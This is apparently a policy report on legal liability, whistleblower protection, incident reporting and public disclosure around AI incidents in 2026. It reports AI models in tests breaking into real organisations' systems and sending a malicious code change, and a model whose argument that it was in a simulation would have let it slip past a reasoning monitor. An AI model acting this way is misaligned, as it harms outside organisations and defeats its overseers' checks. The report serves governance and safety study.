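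Willy Aspinall, a volcanologist who had advised on Montserrat, made a similar point in *Nature* in September 2011, as the L'Aquila trial was opening, when he urged scientists to check their legal position before advising others. In 2004 he and his colleague Stephen Sparks had warned that volcanologists were unlikely to escape legal disputes as a "blame culture" grew. His advice is easy to follow in quiet times but almost impossible during an emergency, when an official may want an answer within an hour.

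### Government staff and EU experts who advise on AI

None of these protections was written for AI incidents, so advisers' protection depends on general law and on who employs them. Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are the best protected. If they told a hospital group that a model was safe to keep running and patients died, the government would replace them as defendant and could then rely on the exceptions for discretion and misrepresentation. The families would probably recover nothing from the staff or the government, though they could still sue the developer or the hospital.

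Staff at the UK AI Security Institute are civil servants, so claimants would normally sue their department, but the criminal duties still apply to staff personally. Testing differs from advising. In the incident that the institute reported in August 2026, for example, it was running the Claude model itself, so anyone harmed in such a case could complain about what the institute did, a more familiar kind of claim than one about bad advice. The New Zealand judge in the Whakaari case made much the same distinction.

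Independent experts on the EU's scientific panel can alert the European Commission's AI Office to dangerous general-purpose models. Under the EU treaties, the Union must pay for damage that its institutions and staff cause in their duties, and officials are immune from legal proceedings over official acts. Panel members are not officials. The treaties also extend some privileges to members of the Union's "advisory bodies", but that phrase may mean only two long-standing committees. The 2025 regulation that set up the panel does not appear to include an indemnity for them. If a developer lost money after a mistaken alert, it would most likely sue the Union, but a panel member could not be certain of that.

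### Evaluators and unpaid academics

Contracted evaluators, such as METR or a security firm, have whatever protection their contract and insurance provide. An evaluator can ask the developer to cover claims by third parties, but a small non-profit has little bargaining power, and such an indemnity helps only if the developer can and will pay. Insurance is also becoming less certain because some American insurers have introduced exclusions for claims involving generative AI.

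The British water and aircraft cases suggest how a court might treat an evaluator. An evaluator who publishes a general assessment of a model resembles the scientists who tested the wells, while one whose approval a developer needs before switching the model back on resembles the aircraft inspector. Giving evaluators more power during an incident would therefore also increase their liability, which anyone proposing it should plan for.

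Unpaid academics are the most exposed to liability. A university's insurance may cover only work done as part of the job, which may not include a late-night call from a hospital. The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects volunteers for non-profits and public bodies from claims of negligence, but not gross negligence. It does not cover people who help a company for free. An unpaid academic working on behalf of a federal agency can sometimes count as a federal employee and so receive the Westfall protection.

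California may already have a partial solution. The section of state law that protects its earthquake council also gives volunteers registered with the state's Office of Emergency Services the same immunities as state employees when they carry out authorised functions. This protection isn't limited to earthquakes, and the same office receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents. The state could register AI researchers in advance and call on them when a report arrives. It is untested whether a court would treat judging an AI model as an authorised function.

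Researchers who investigate a model without its developer's permission face another danger. The developer can sue them or close their accounts for breaking its terms of use, and American computer-crime and copyright law may also apply. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a *safe harbour*, a commitment by developers not to punish good-faith safety research that follows agreed rules for disclosure. More than a hundred researchers signed a letter supporting the idea.

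The existing protections for advisers are mostly promises. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy concerns security flaws, and a model that gives dangerous medical advice may not have a security flaw. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI models. During an incident, researchers might have to test a live system within hours, and few would have time to ask the developer's lawyers first.

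### Employees who want to speak up

A developer's own staff rarely pay damages. California, where several leading developers are based, requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs, including the cost of defending a civil suit. Employees' greater fear is dismissal for contradicting the company. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their equity in the company. It dropped the practice after it became public in 2024.

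Whistleblower laws now give AI workers some protection, but what it covers depends heavily on where they work.

| | Who is protected | Whom they may tell | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues who can investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law |
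| **EU whistleblower directive** | Employees, contractors, volunteers and former staff | The employer, public authorities and, in some emergencies, the public | Breaches of the AI Act, since August 2026 |
| **UK employment law** | Employees and many individual contractors | The employer, listed regulators and, under strict conditions, others | Dangers to health or safety, crimes and breaches of legal duties |

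SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law does not cover outside evaluators or employees in unrelated jobs, and few dangers meet its threshold for catastrophic risk. An engineer who discovers that a dosing tool is overdosing individual patients would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would also protect contractors.

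The European directive fits an unfolding incident best. It allows people to go public without reporting internally first if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. It also frees them from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if the disclosure was necessary. But the danger must involve a breach of EU law, and an AI incident can occur without one.

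SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who warns the people in danger. If an engineer at an AI developer realised that the company's model was inside another company's servers, the engineer could safely tell a manager or the attorney general. But the law wouldn't protect the engineer for phoning the other company's security team, who could act on the warning fastest, even if the manager did nothing.

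## Who assesses an AI incident today

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute each learned that AI models in tests had acted against real organisations. Each decided for itself how serious this was, whom to tell and when. No public authority had the job of making those judgments for them.

### How the incidents came to light

Anthropic began searching its test records on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI named its own models as the cause of the Hugging Face break-in. By Friday, Anthropic had identified three cases in which Claude had entered an outside organisation's systems. It contacted the three organisations on Monday and told the public on Thursday 30 July, when it was still trying to reach one of them.

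Anthropic's quick search used an AI agent to look through about 141,000 records, but the agent overlooked a batch of tests in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while gathering records for METR, the outside evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The public heard about the January incident in September, about eight months later.

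All four happened in tests built by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers. The test machines should have been offline, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic said that checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic's search, and Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told the other developers concerned before the end of the month. Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Meta was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

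Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal reported it, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google said its security team had contacted the three companies. Irregular then confirmed that the breaches at Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were all part of one issue. The OpenAI cases it meant are separate from the Hugging Face break-in. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the public learned about the issue in stages over seven weeks.

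The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed its own case much sooner. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They declared a security incident and ended every run within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities the same day, Out-Law News reported. In 10 of the 122 test runs, models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took two. Before publishing its report in August, AISI told GitHub, the code-sharing platform the models had used, and worked with it to notify affected users.

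Even so, the models had been acting for three days before the alert. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In the most serious case, a maintainer of an open-source project rejected a malicious change to its code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

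| Case | Who noticed | Who assessed it | When the public learned | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI models at Hugging Face, July** | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, METR and Redwood | 16 July, and the cause on 21 July | OpenAI; Hugging Face ended the intrusion |
| **Claude, three cases from April** | Anthropic, in July | Anthropic, then METR | 30 July | Anthropic or Irregular |
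| **Claude, January** | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, then METR | September | Anthropic or Irregular |
| **British tests, July** | The institute's security team | The institute, with a METR review planned | August | The institute |
| **Meta** | Irregular told Meta in late July | Meta | 5 August | Meta or Irregular |
| **Google, May** | Irregular told Google in late July | Google | 18 September | Google or Irregular |

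Irregular and the developers shared control of the tests, but they seem not to have settled who was checking what. A source told Sabin that they had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run.

### Deciding what kind of failure it was

Google said it kept silent about the incidents because it did not consider them examples of *misalignment*, meaning a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend. It called them "mistaken identity", because Gemini mistook the websites for part of the exercise and stopped once it identified them as real. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, who told The Verge that the model had "acted appropriately". The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked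 three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the incidents did not require public disclosure.

Public disclosure helps people the developer doesn't know about, including other developers with the same fault. OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and that search led Irregular to warn the others. Google's decision not to make an announcement can be defended, because it had contacted the companies concerned, the tests were over, and there was nothing for the public to do. But if OpenAI had kept quiet for the same reasons, the organisations that Claude entered might still not know.

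Google's classification may also be wrong. In July, Anthropic also judged its incidents closer to operational failures, and one of its models had stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic later reran that model from different points in the record, and it kept attacking in most of the reruns. The company concluded that the original stop may have been luck. Google's defence of Gemini relies on the same kind of evidence, that the model stopped in all three incidents.

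Constantin argues that four developers separately losing control of their models would tell us about what AI can do, whereas one misconfigured test environment tells us about managing a supplier. This fairly corrects the impression of four independent breakouts, but it covers only how the models got online. In its September review, Anthropic also examined what Claude did next and found that it had dismissed good evidence that its targets were real. A developer that examines only how its model got online can honestly report the incident as a supplier's mistake.

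### How much danger remained

People who use these models need to know whether something similar could happen to them. Anthropic came closest to answering this when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic was cautious about applying these results to the real world because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation.

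These percentages are not danger estimates, because they give the chance of harm once a model is already in an unusual situation. The chance of harm over a month is

P(harm) = P(situation arises) × P(harmful action, if it does)

Suppose a newer model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting such a situation in a month, and a 30% chance of causing harm if it does. The monthly chance of harm is then 0.003%. If the chance of meeting the situation is 1 in 100, the monthly chance of harm is 0.3%, a hundred times higher. Uncertainty about how often the situation arises therefore matters far more than whether the chance of harm in it is 80% or 30%.

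Anthropic said the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that its released models have safeguards that the tests had switched off. The British institute said it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was in other settings. Both statements seem reasonable given the evidence, but neither gave a bank or hospital deciding whether to suspend Claude a probability to compare with the cost.

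Outsiders could not easily supply one. Rerunning a model from the middle of an incident requires the model and the full record, and the developer has both. Even so, the developer's tools can fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for dangerous behaviour in a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. This is a reason to be cautious about using Claude to search Claude's records, although the wider search did find all four known incidents again.

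Outsiders get access on varying terms. For the Claude incidents, METR may read records from outside the period in question and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report had much narrower terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. The veto matters even though Anthropic didn't use it, because readers would never have learned of a blocked review.

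Outside assessments also take time. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their technical reports on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI named its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Forlini also listed matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed. Such reports can correct a developer's account, but they come too late to guide anyone during an incident.

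### Acting without an estimate

Website operators faced a different kind of AI emergency in October 2026, after security researchers used AI models to find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. The fixes came out on 21 October. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had exploited the flaws on a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

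The operators had no reliable probability of attack either. But they controlled the websites, so they could act without permission and reverse the restriction within hours. Under the cost-loss rule, a step with minor drawbacks that might prevent a serious loss is worth taking even if the probability of that loss is low.

The absence of mass attacks by late October doesn't show whether the operators were right or over-reacted, since the restrictions and fixes may have helped prevent such attacks. The operators could make the choice because they knew about the danger, but the organisations that Claude entered couldn't until Anthropic contacted them.

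### Who must receive a report

California and the European Union have laws on reporting AI incidents, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws with Chinese policy.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the recipient can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
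| **California's SB 53** | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the urgent cases | Nothing under this law, though the attorney general can seek fines |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No power to halt a model, though the attorney general can seek fines |
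| **EU AI Act and its Code of Practice** | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, and up to 15 for other harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing |

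Developers that don't sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, which requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make a developer's lawyers less reluctant to report early. The Act has a separate reporting duty for AI in high-risk uses, such as hiring. The EU agreed in 2026 to postpone the main rules for those uses until at least December 2027.

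Like the Hugging Face break-in, the other test incidents of 2026 do not seem to fit the Californian triggers that require harm. The fourth trigger, deceiving a developer to get around its controls, probably doesn't cover Claude's four break-ins either, because Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is a closer match, although whether it covers a break-in that began in a developer's own tests is debatable. Outsiders may not find out whether a developer filed a report, because California exempts these reports from public records requests and the EU treats them as confidential.

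California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic discovered the January break-in in August, so even if the law had covered it, a report that month could have been on time. The deadline pushes developers to report known incidents sooner, but gives them no reason to search their records for others.

Ordinary data-breach laws have a similar weakness. They usually require the organisation that held the data to notify regulators and customers, but an organisation that hasn't noticed the intrusion can't do that until the developer contacts it.

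The US has no general federal requirement to report AI incidents. The federal government instead has voluntary agreements with developers. In May, the Commerce Department announced that it would test the most powerful models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the announcement later disappeared from the department's website. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter about the Meta case that called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. A presidential order of December 2025 targeted the state laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that generally only Congress can override them.

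### Who can order a developer to act

Receiving an incident report does not give a regulator the power to stop anything. California's emergency office can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies. The governor has broad powers after declaring a state of emergency, but SB 53 sets no threshold for declaring one over an AI incident. Until the governor does so, the office would have to rely on persuading the developer.

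The European Commission has the strongest powers over a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce them with fines. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and then ask for restrictions. These steps suit a dangerous model that will stay on the market for months, but they would be slow if a model were already attacking a hospital.

Regulators that issue licences can act faster. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. About three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits with immediate effect. The state can't suspend developers of general-purpose models in this way, because they don't need a permit there.

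Private parties can usually act fastest, and they do not need a legal definition of an AI incident to do so. A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, a hospital can disconnect a tool, and a platform can delete an account. PyPI, for instance, removed Claude's malicious package through its own automatic security checks.

### China's plans and the channel with Washington

China has gone further than most countries in including AI in its emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as risks to monitor and prevent. China's emergency law divides the work into four phases: preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding.

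In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. They sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, providers should monitor their systems continuously, act quickly and review their response afterwards. Zhang and colleagues still consider preparedness underdeveloped, because current rules mostly address harmful content and security breaches. They want developers to commit in advance to taking specific precautions if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability.

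China also has strict reporting deadlines for cybersecurity incidents, some of which would involve AI. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. The Chinese government has more power to act on these reports than American authorities do. Under the cybersecurity law, for example, the State Council can approve restrictions on network communications in a particular area during a major security incident.

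A fast reporting system still depends on officials being willing to use it. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built a national network through which hospitals could report unusual diseases directly, but local officials in Wuhan slowed the reporting of the first Covid-19 cases. People in any country could also be reluctant to report an AI incident if they expect to be blamed.

An AI incident can also start in one country and cause harm in another. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to columnist Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

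The channel lets each government warn or question the other, but neither can use it to switch off a model in the other's territory. It works only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined.

Most other countries have less in place. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in cross-border information exchange and joint exercises. Because it used only public information, it could have missed confidential arrangements between governments.

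### No agreed point for declaring an emergency

Japan's forecasters now raise the alert level at Mount Ontake when they count 50 volcanic earthquakes in a day. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, covers incidents in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. It found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and developers' published safety policies were inconsistent about how to raise the alarm.

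Somani and colleagues found that part of the problem arose before the decision. Governments and researchers did not agree on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control, or which warning signs to look for. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. Models might also behave differently when tested, and anyone can modify an openly released model without its developer knowing.

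The study appeared in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face break-in, and the later incidents fit its findings. The British institute declared a security incident within an hour, using its own criteria. Google learned that its model had entered three companies' systems and judged that it didn't need to announce anything. Because there is no shared threshold, nobody can say that either organization broke a rule.

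### How escalation criteria perform on past incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested what a threshold might look like. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, borrowing from rules in public health, finance and other fields. Assessors apply the criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
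2. Does some existing rule exclude it, as with military uses?
3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control? If so, escalate immediately, whether or not anyone has been harmed.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
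6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The result is "escalate" (for international coordination), "alert" (for sharing information or offering support) or "discard". For each of ten incidents, the researchers asked at which criterion it would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. They then changed details of each incident to see when the result changed.

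Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack that used AI. One discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. A discard means only that the incident needs no international response, so a country's police might still treat it as an emergency.

Harm that builds up from many small events was harder to classify. The cases included sexual deepfakes, which AI generated at a peak of about 6,700 an hour, and psychological harm to people talking to chatbots. No single image or conversation met the threshold, so these cases qualified only after the assessors grouped them under the fourth criterion. Gomez and colleagues report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm on their scale. The test required level 4, so it is unclear how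 both passed, but the assessors' own judgment of the combined harm seems to have decided it.

The study has other limits. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and applied the test, without an independent list of which incidents deserved escalation. The study can therefore show where criteria become ambiguous, but not how often emergencies are missed. It also provides little evidence about false alarms, because the team selected cases in areas that already worry regulators.

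The most useful findings concern existing laws, which the researchers think will miss incidents for four reasons:

- **Most triggers require harm.** A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon without ever learning what that person did next. By contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, however few people are ill.
- **Laws mostly treat incidents one at a time.** EU rules for banks and other financial firms require them to combine related computer failures with the same cause. SB 53 has no such provision.
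- **Some thresholds are hard to apply.** A developer can't easily tell when its model has infringed a fundamental right, which is one of the EU's triggers. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is clear but leaves out moderate harm.
- **Some harm has no start or end.** In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. There was no single event to report.

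For continuing harm, Gomez and colleagues propose copying how banks handle fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A regulator could respond to an unusual change in the rate of harm, but all developers would first have to define and count the harm the same way.

How the criteria apply depends heavily on who has the information, as the Irregular tests show. Claude's break-ins might count as a developer losing control, which would mean immediate escalation. Anthropic could reply that its models never abandoned their assigned task. Even if that argument succeeded, the fourth criterion would group the cases at four developers because they shared a cause. But in late July only Irregular knew about the cases at all four, and SB 53 requires developers, not the firms that test their models, to report.

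### What the US standards agency left open

The US government has asked NIST, its standards agency, to help bring AI into incident response. According to the slides for its May 2026 workshop, NIST distinguishes attacks on AI systems from misuse and malfunction, and plans guidance on each.

Under the working definitions, an attack on an AI system counts as an incident if it puts the system in imminent danger, but misuse or malfunction counts only once it has caused harm. If staff caught a model's dangerous behaviour just before it hurt someone, it would not count as an incident. The slides suggest that the agency might also limit harm to national security or public safety. In that case, a faulty dosing tool that injured one patient might not count either.

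The Hugging Face break-in two months later would have been difficult to classify under the proposed division. It was an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and a malfunction of OpenAI's own models during a test, so the two companies would have consulted different guidance about the same event.

Raunak and Cihon asked participants basic questions, including whether existing guidance on computer security incidents was sufficient and whether AI incidents were any different. The programme included a panel on roles and responsibilities for AI agents, but the slides do not assign any roles, including which agency would judge how dangerous an unfolding incident is or declare an emergency.

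## Laws on what developers and officials tell the public about danger

No public authority has the job of announcing an AI incident, so the developer usually gives the first account of what its model did. If it plays the danger down, a state attorney general, customers or shareholders may accuse it of making misleading statements, but somebody may quote a frank description against it in court.

### Bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk

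California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents and limits what they may tell the public. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Companies with yearly revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

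California's exception for honest statements also requires them to be reasonable. The inquiry into mad cow disease found that British ministers honestly believed beef was safe, but under a rule like California's, a court would still have asked whether the evidence justified so much confidence. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the exception by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

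The ban covers only catastrophic risk and has the same high threshold of casualties or damage as the reporting rules. A developer could lie about a dosing tool that had poisoned one patient without breaching the ban. But the ban can apply even when an incident isn't reportable. SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, an omission that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If OpenAI had misled people about the catastrophic risk from the models involved, the ban could still have applied. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.

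Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and no court appears to have interpreted the ban yet. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the safeguards its own framework required, which OpenAI denied. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he blames the hack on OpenAI's lack of safeguards, a claim that concerns the company's conduct more than its public statements.

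New York's equivalent law takes effect on 1 January 2027, after the governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording as California's law, including the exception. The ban applies to all developers of the most powerful models, but only the large ones face the penalty, which is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens can't sue under the act.

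A ban on misleading statements may lead companies to say less about catastrophic risk. Commenters debated this under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and one replied that penalizing misleading statements does more good than harm as long as developers also have to publish detailed statements about the risk. SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. During an incident, though, it requires only a confidential report to the state, so a developer can comply without telling the public anything.

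### Customers and investors

Older laws cover many more statements. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statement, or omission, is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. States have similar laws. The National Law Review reports that New York's attorney general can now act over a single deceptive act. One press statement could qualify. The state has also banned "unfair" and "abusive" practices since February 2026, but individuals can sue only over deception, according to Mondaq's *Consumer protection or business protection*.

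A company can commit an offence by leaving out facts about an accident, as the driverless car company Cruise did. After the San Francisco accident that led California to suspend its permits, Cruise told journalists that another car had hit the pedestrian first and that its own had braked hard. Both statements were true, but Cruise left out that its car had then dragged her, and it kept giving this account after its staff had seen video of the accident. It also left the dragging out of a report to federal safety regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

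American securities law protects people who buy and sell shares. Under its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, a company may not leave out a fact if the omission makes what it did say misleading. Investors who sue must also show that the company knew its statement was misleading, or was reckless about that, and that they lost money as a result. Under the Supreme Court's test, whether a fact about a possible event matters depends on both the event's probability and its size. Investors can therefore be entitled to hear about a small chance of a very large liability.

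In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b), which bans misleading half-truths, merely by saying nothing. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about the documents companies file when they sell shares, it held that an honest opinion can mislead if the company leaves out how little it did to check. For example, a company that says "we believe the system is safe" implies that somebody has examined it. Under these rulings, a company takes less legal risk by saying nothing than by reassuring people on thin evidence. However, public companies must disclose serious cybersecurity incidents and describe the main risks to their business.

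### Candour from officials

Consumer and securities laws mostly do not reach public officials, and the residents who sued Christine Todd Whitman over New York's air also failed with their claims under the US Constitution. England has gone further with hospitals, which since 2014 have had a *duty of candour*, a legal obligation to tell patients when treatment has seriously harmed them, to apologise and to follow up in writing. If an AI dosing tool gave a patient a dangerous overdose, the hospital would have to tell that patient, whatever the tool's developer announced. In 2020 a court ordered the hospital trust in Plymouth to pay about £12,500 in the first prosecution for breaching the duty. Under English law an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, which removes one reason for withholding it.

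The government introduced a wider measure, the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, in September 2025. Campaigners call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster that killed 97 people and that police falsely blamed on the fans. As introduced, the bill would oblige public bodies and officials to be open with inquiries and investigations. It would also create an offence of misleading the public, punishable by up to two years in prison. In January 2026 the government postponed the bill's final debate in the House of Commons after a dispute with families over how it should apply to the intelligence services.

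To convict an official of misleading the public under the bill, prosecutors would have to prove that the official intended to mislead people or was reckless about it. The conduct would also have to be seriously improper, which means significant or repeated dishonesty on a matter of public concern that harmed people or could have done so. An honest but overconfident official would not be guilty. The ministers who campaigned for British beef would probably not have been guilty either, because the inquiry found that they had not lied. The bill would cover staff at the UK AI Security Institute, who are civil servants, but not a developer speaking for itself.

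### When a warning becomes evidence

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). No defendant had responded by the following day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

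Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases much of its case on the companies' own statements. It quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. It also cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". In a document filed the same week for its planned sale of shares, which the complaint quotes, Anthropic warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs write that the defendants are "not wrong" about these dangers.

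California's Unfair Competition Law, on which they rely, forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To win, the plaintiffs have to clear several hurdles:

- **They must have lost money or property because of the practices.** Since a 2023 ruling by the state's Supreme Court, a non-profit can count resources it diverted to respond to a threat to its mission, but not the cost of the lawsuit.
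- **The practices must break the law.** The plaintiffs call five of them unlawful, including attempts to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. No statute forbids this by name, so they need another law that it breaches, or must persuade the judge that it is unfair. California courts have not settled on one test of unfairness. One version weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness.
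- **A court order must be the right remedy.** The judge would have to find that the danger is continuing and be willing to halt an industry, a decision that many judges would leave to legislators.

The warnings help plaintiffs most on the second point, because a company that has called its technology potentially catastrophic can't easily argue that the harm is imaginary. Courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements as evidence against it. But a 2015 remark about future AI is weak evidence that a model on sale in 2026 is dangerous, and an estimate covering the whole future of AI doesn't show that one company's practice is unlawful.

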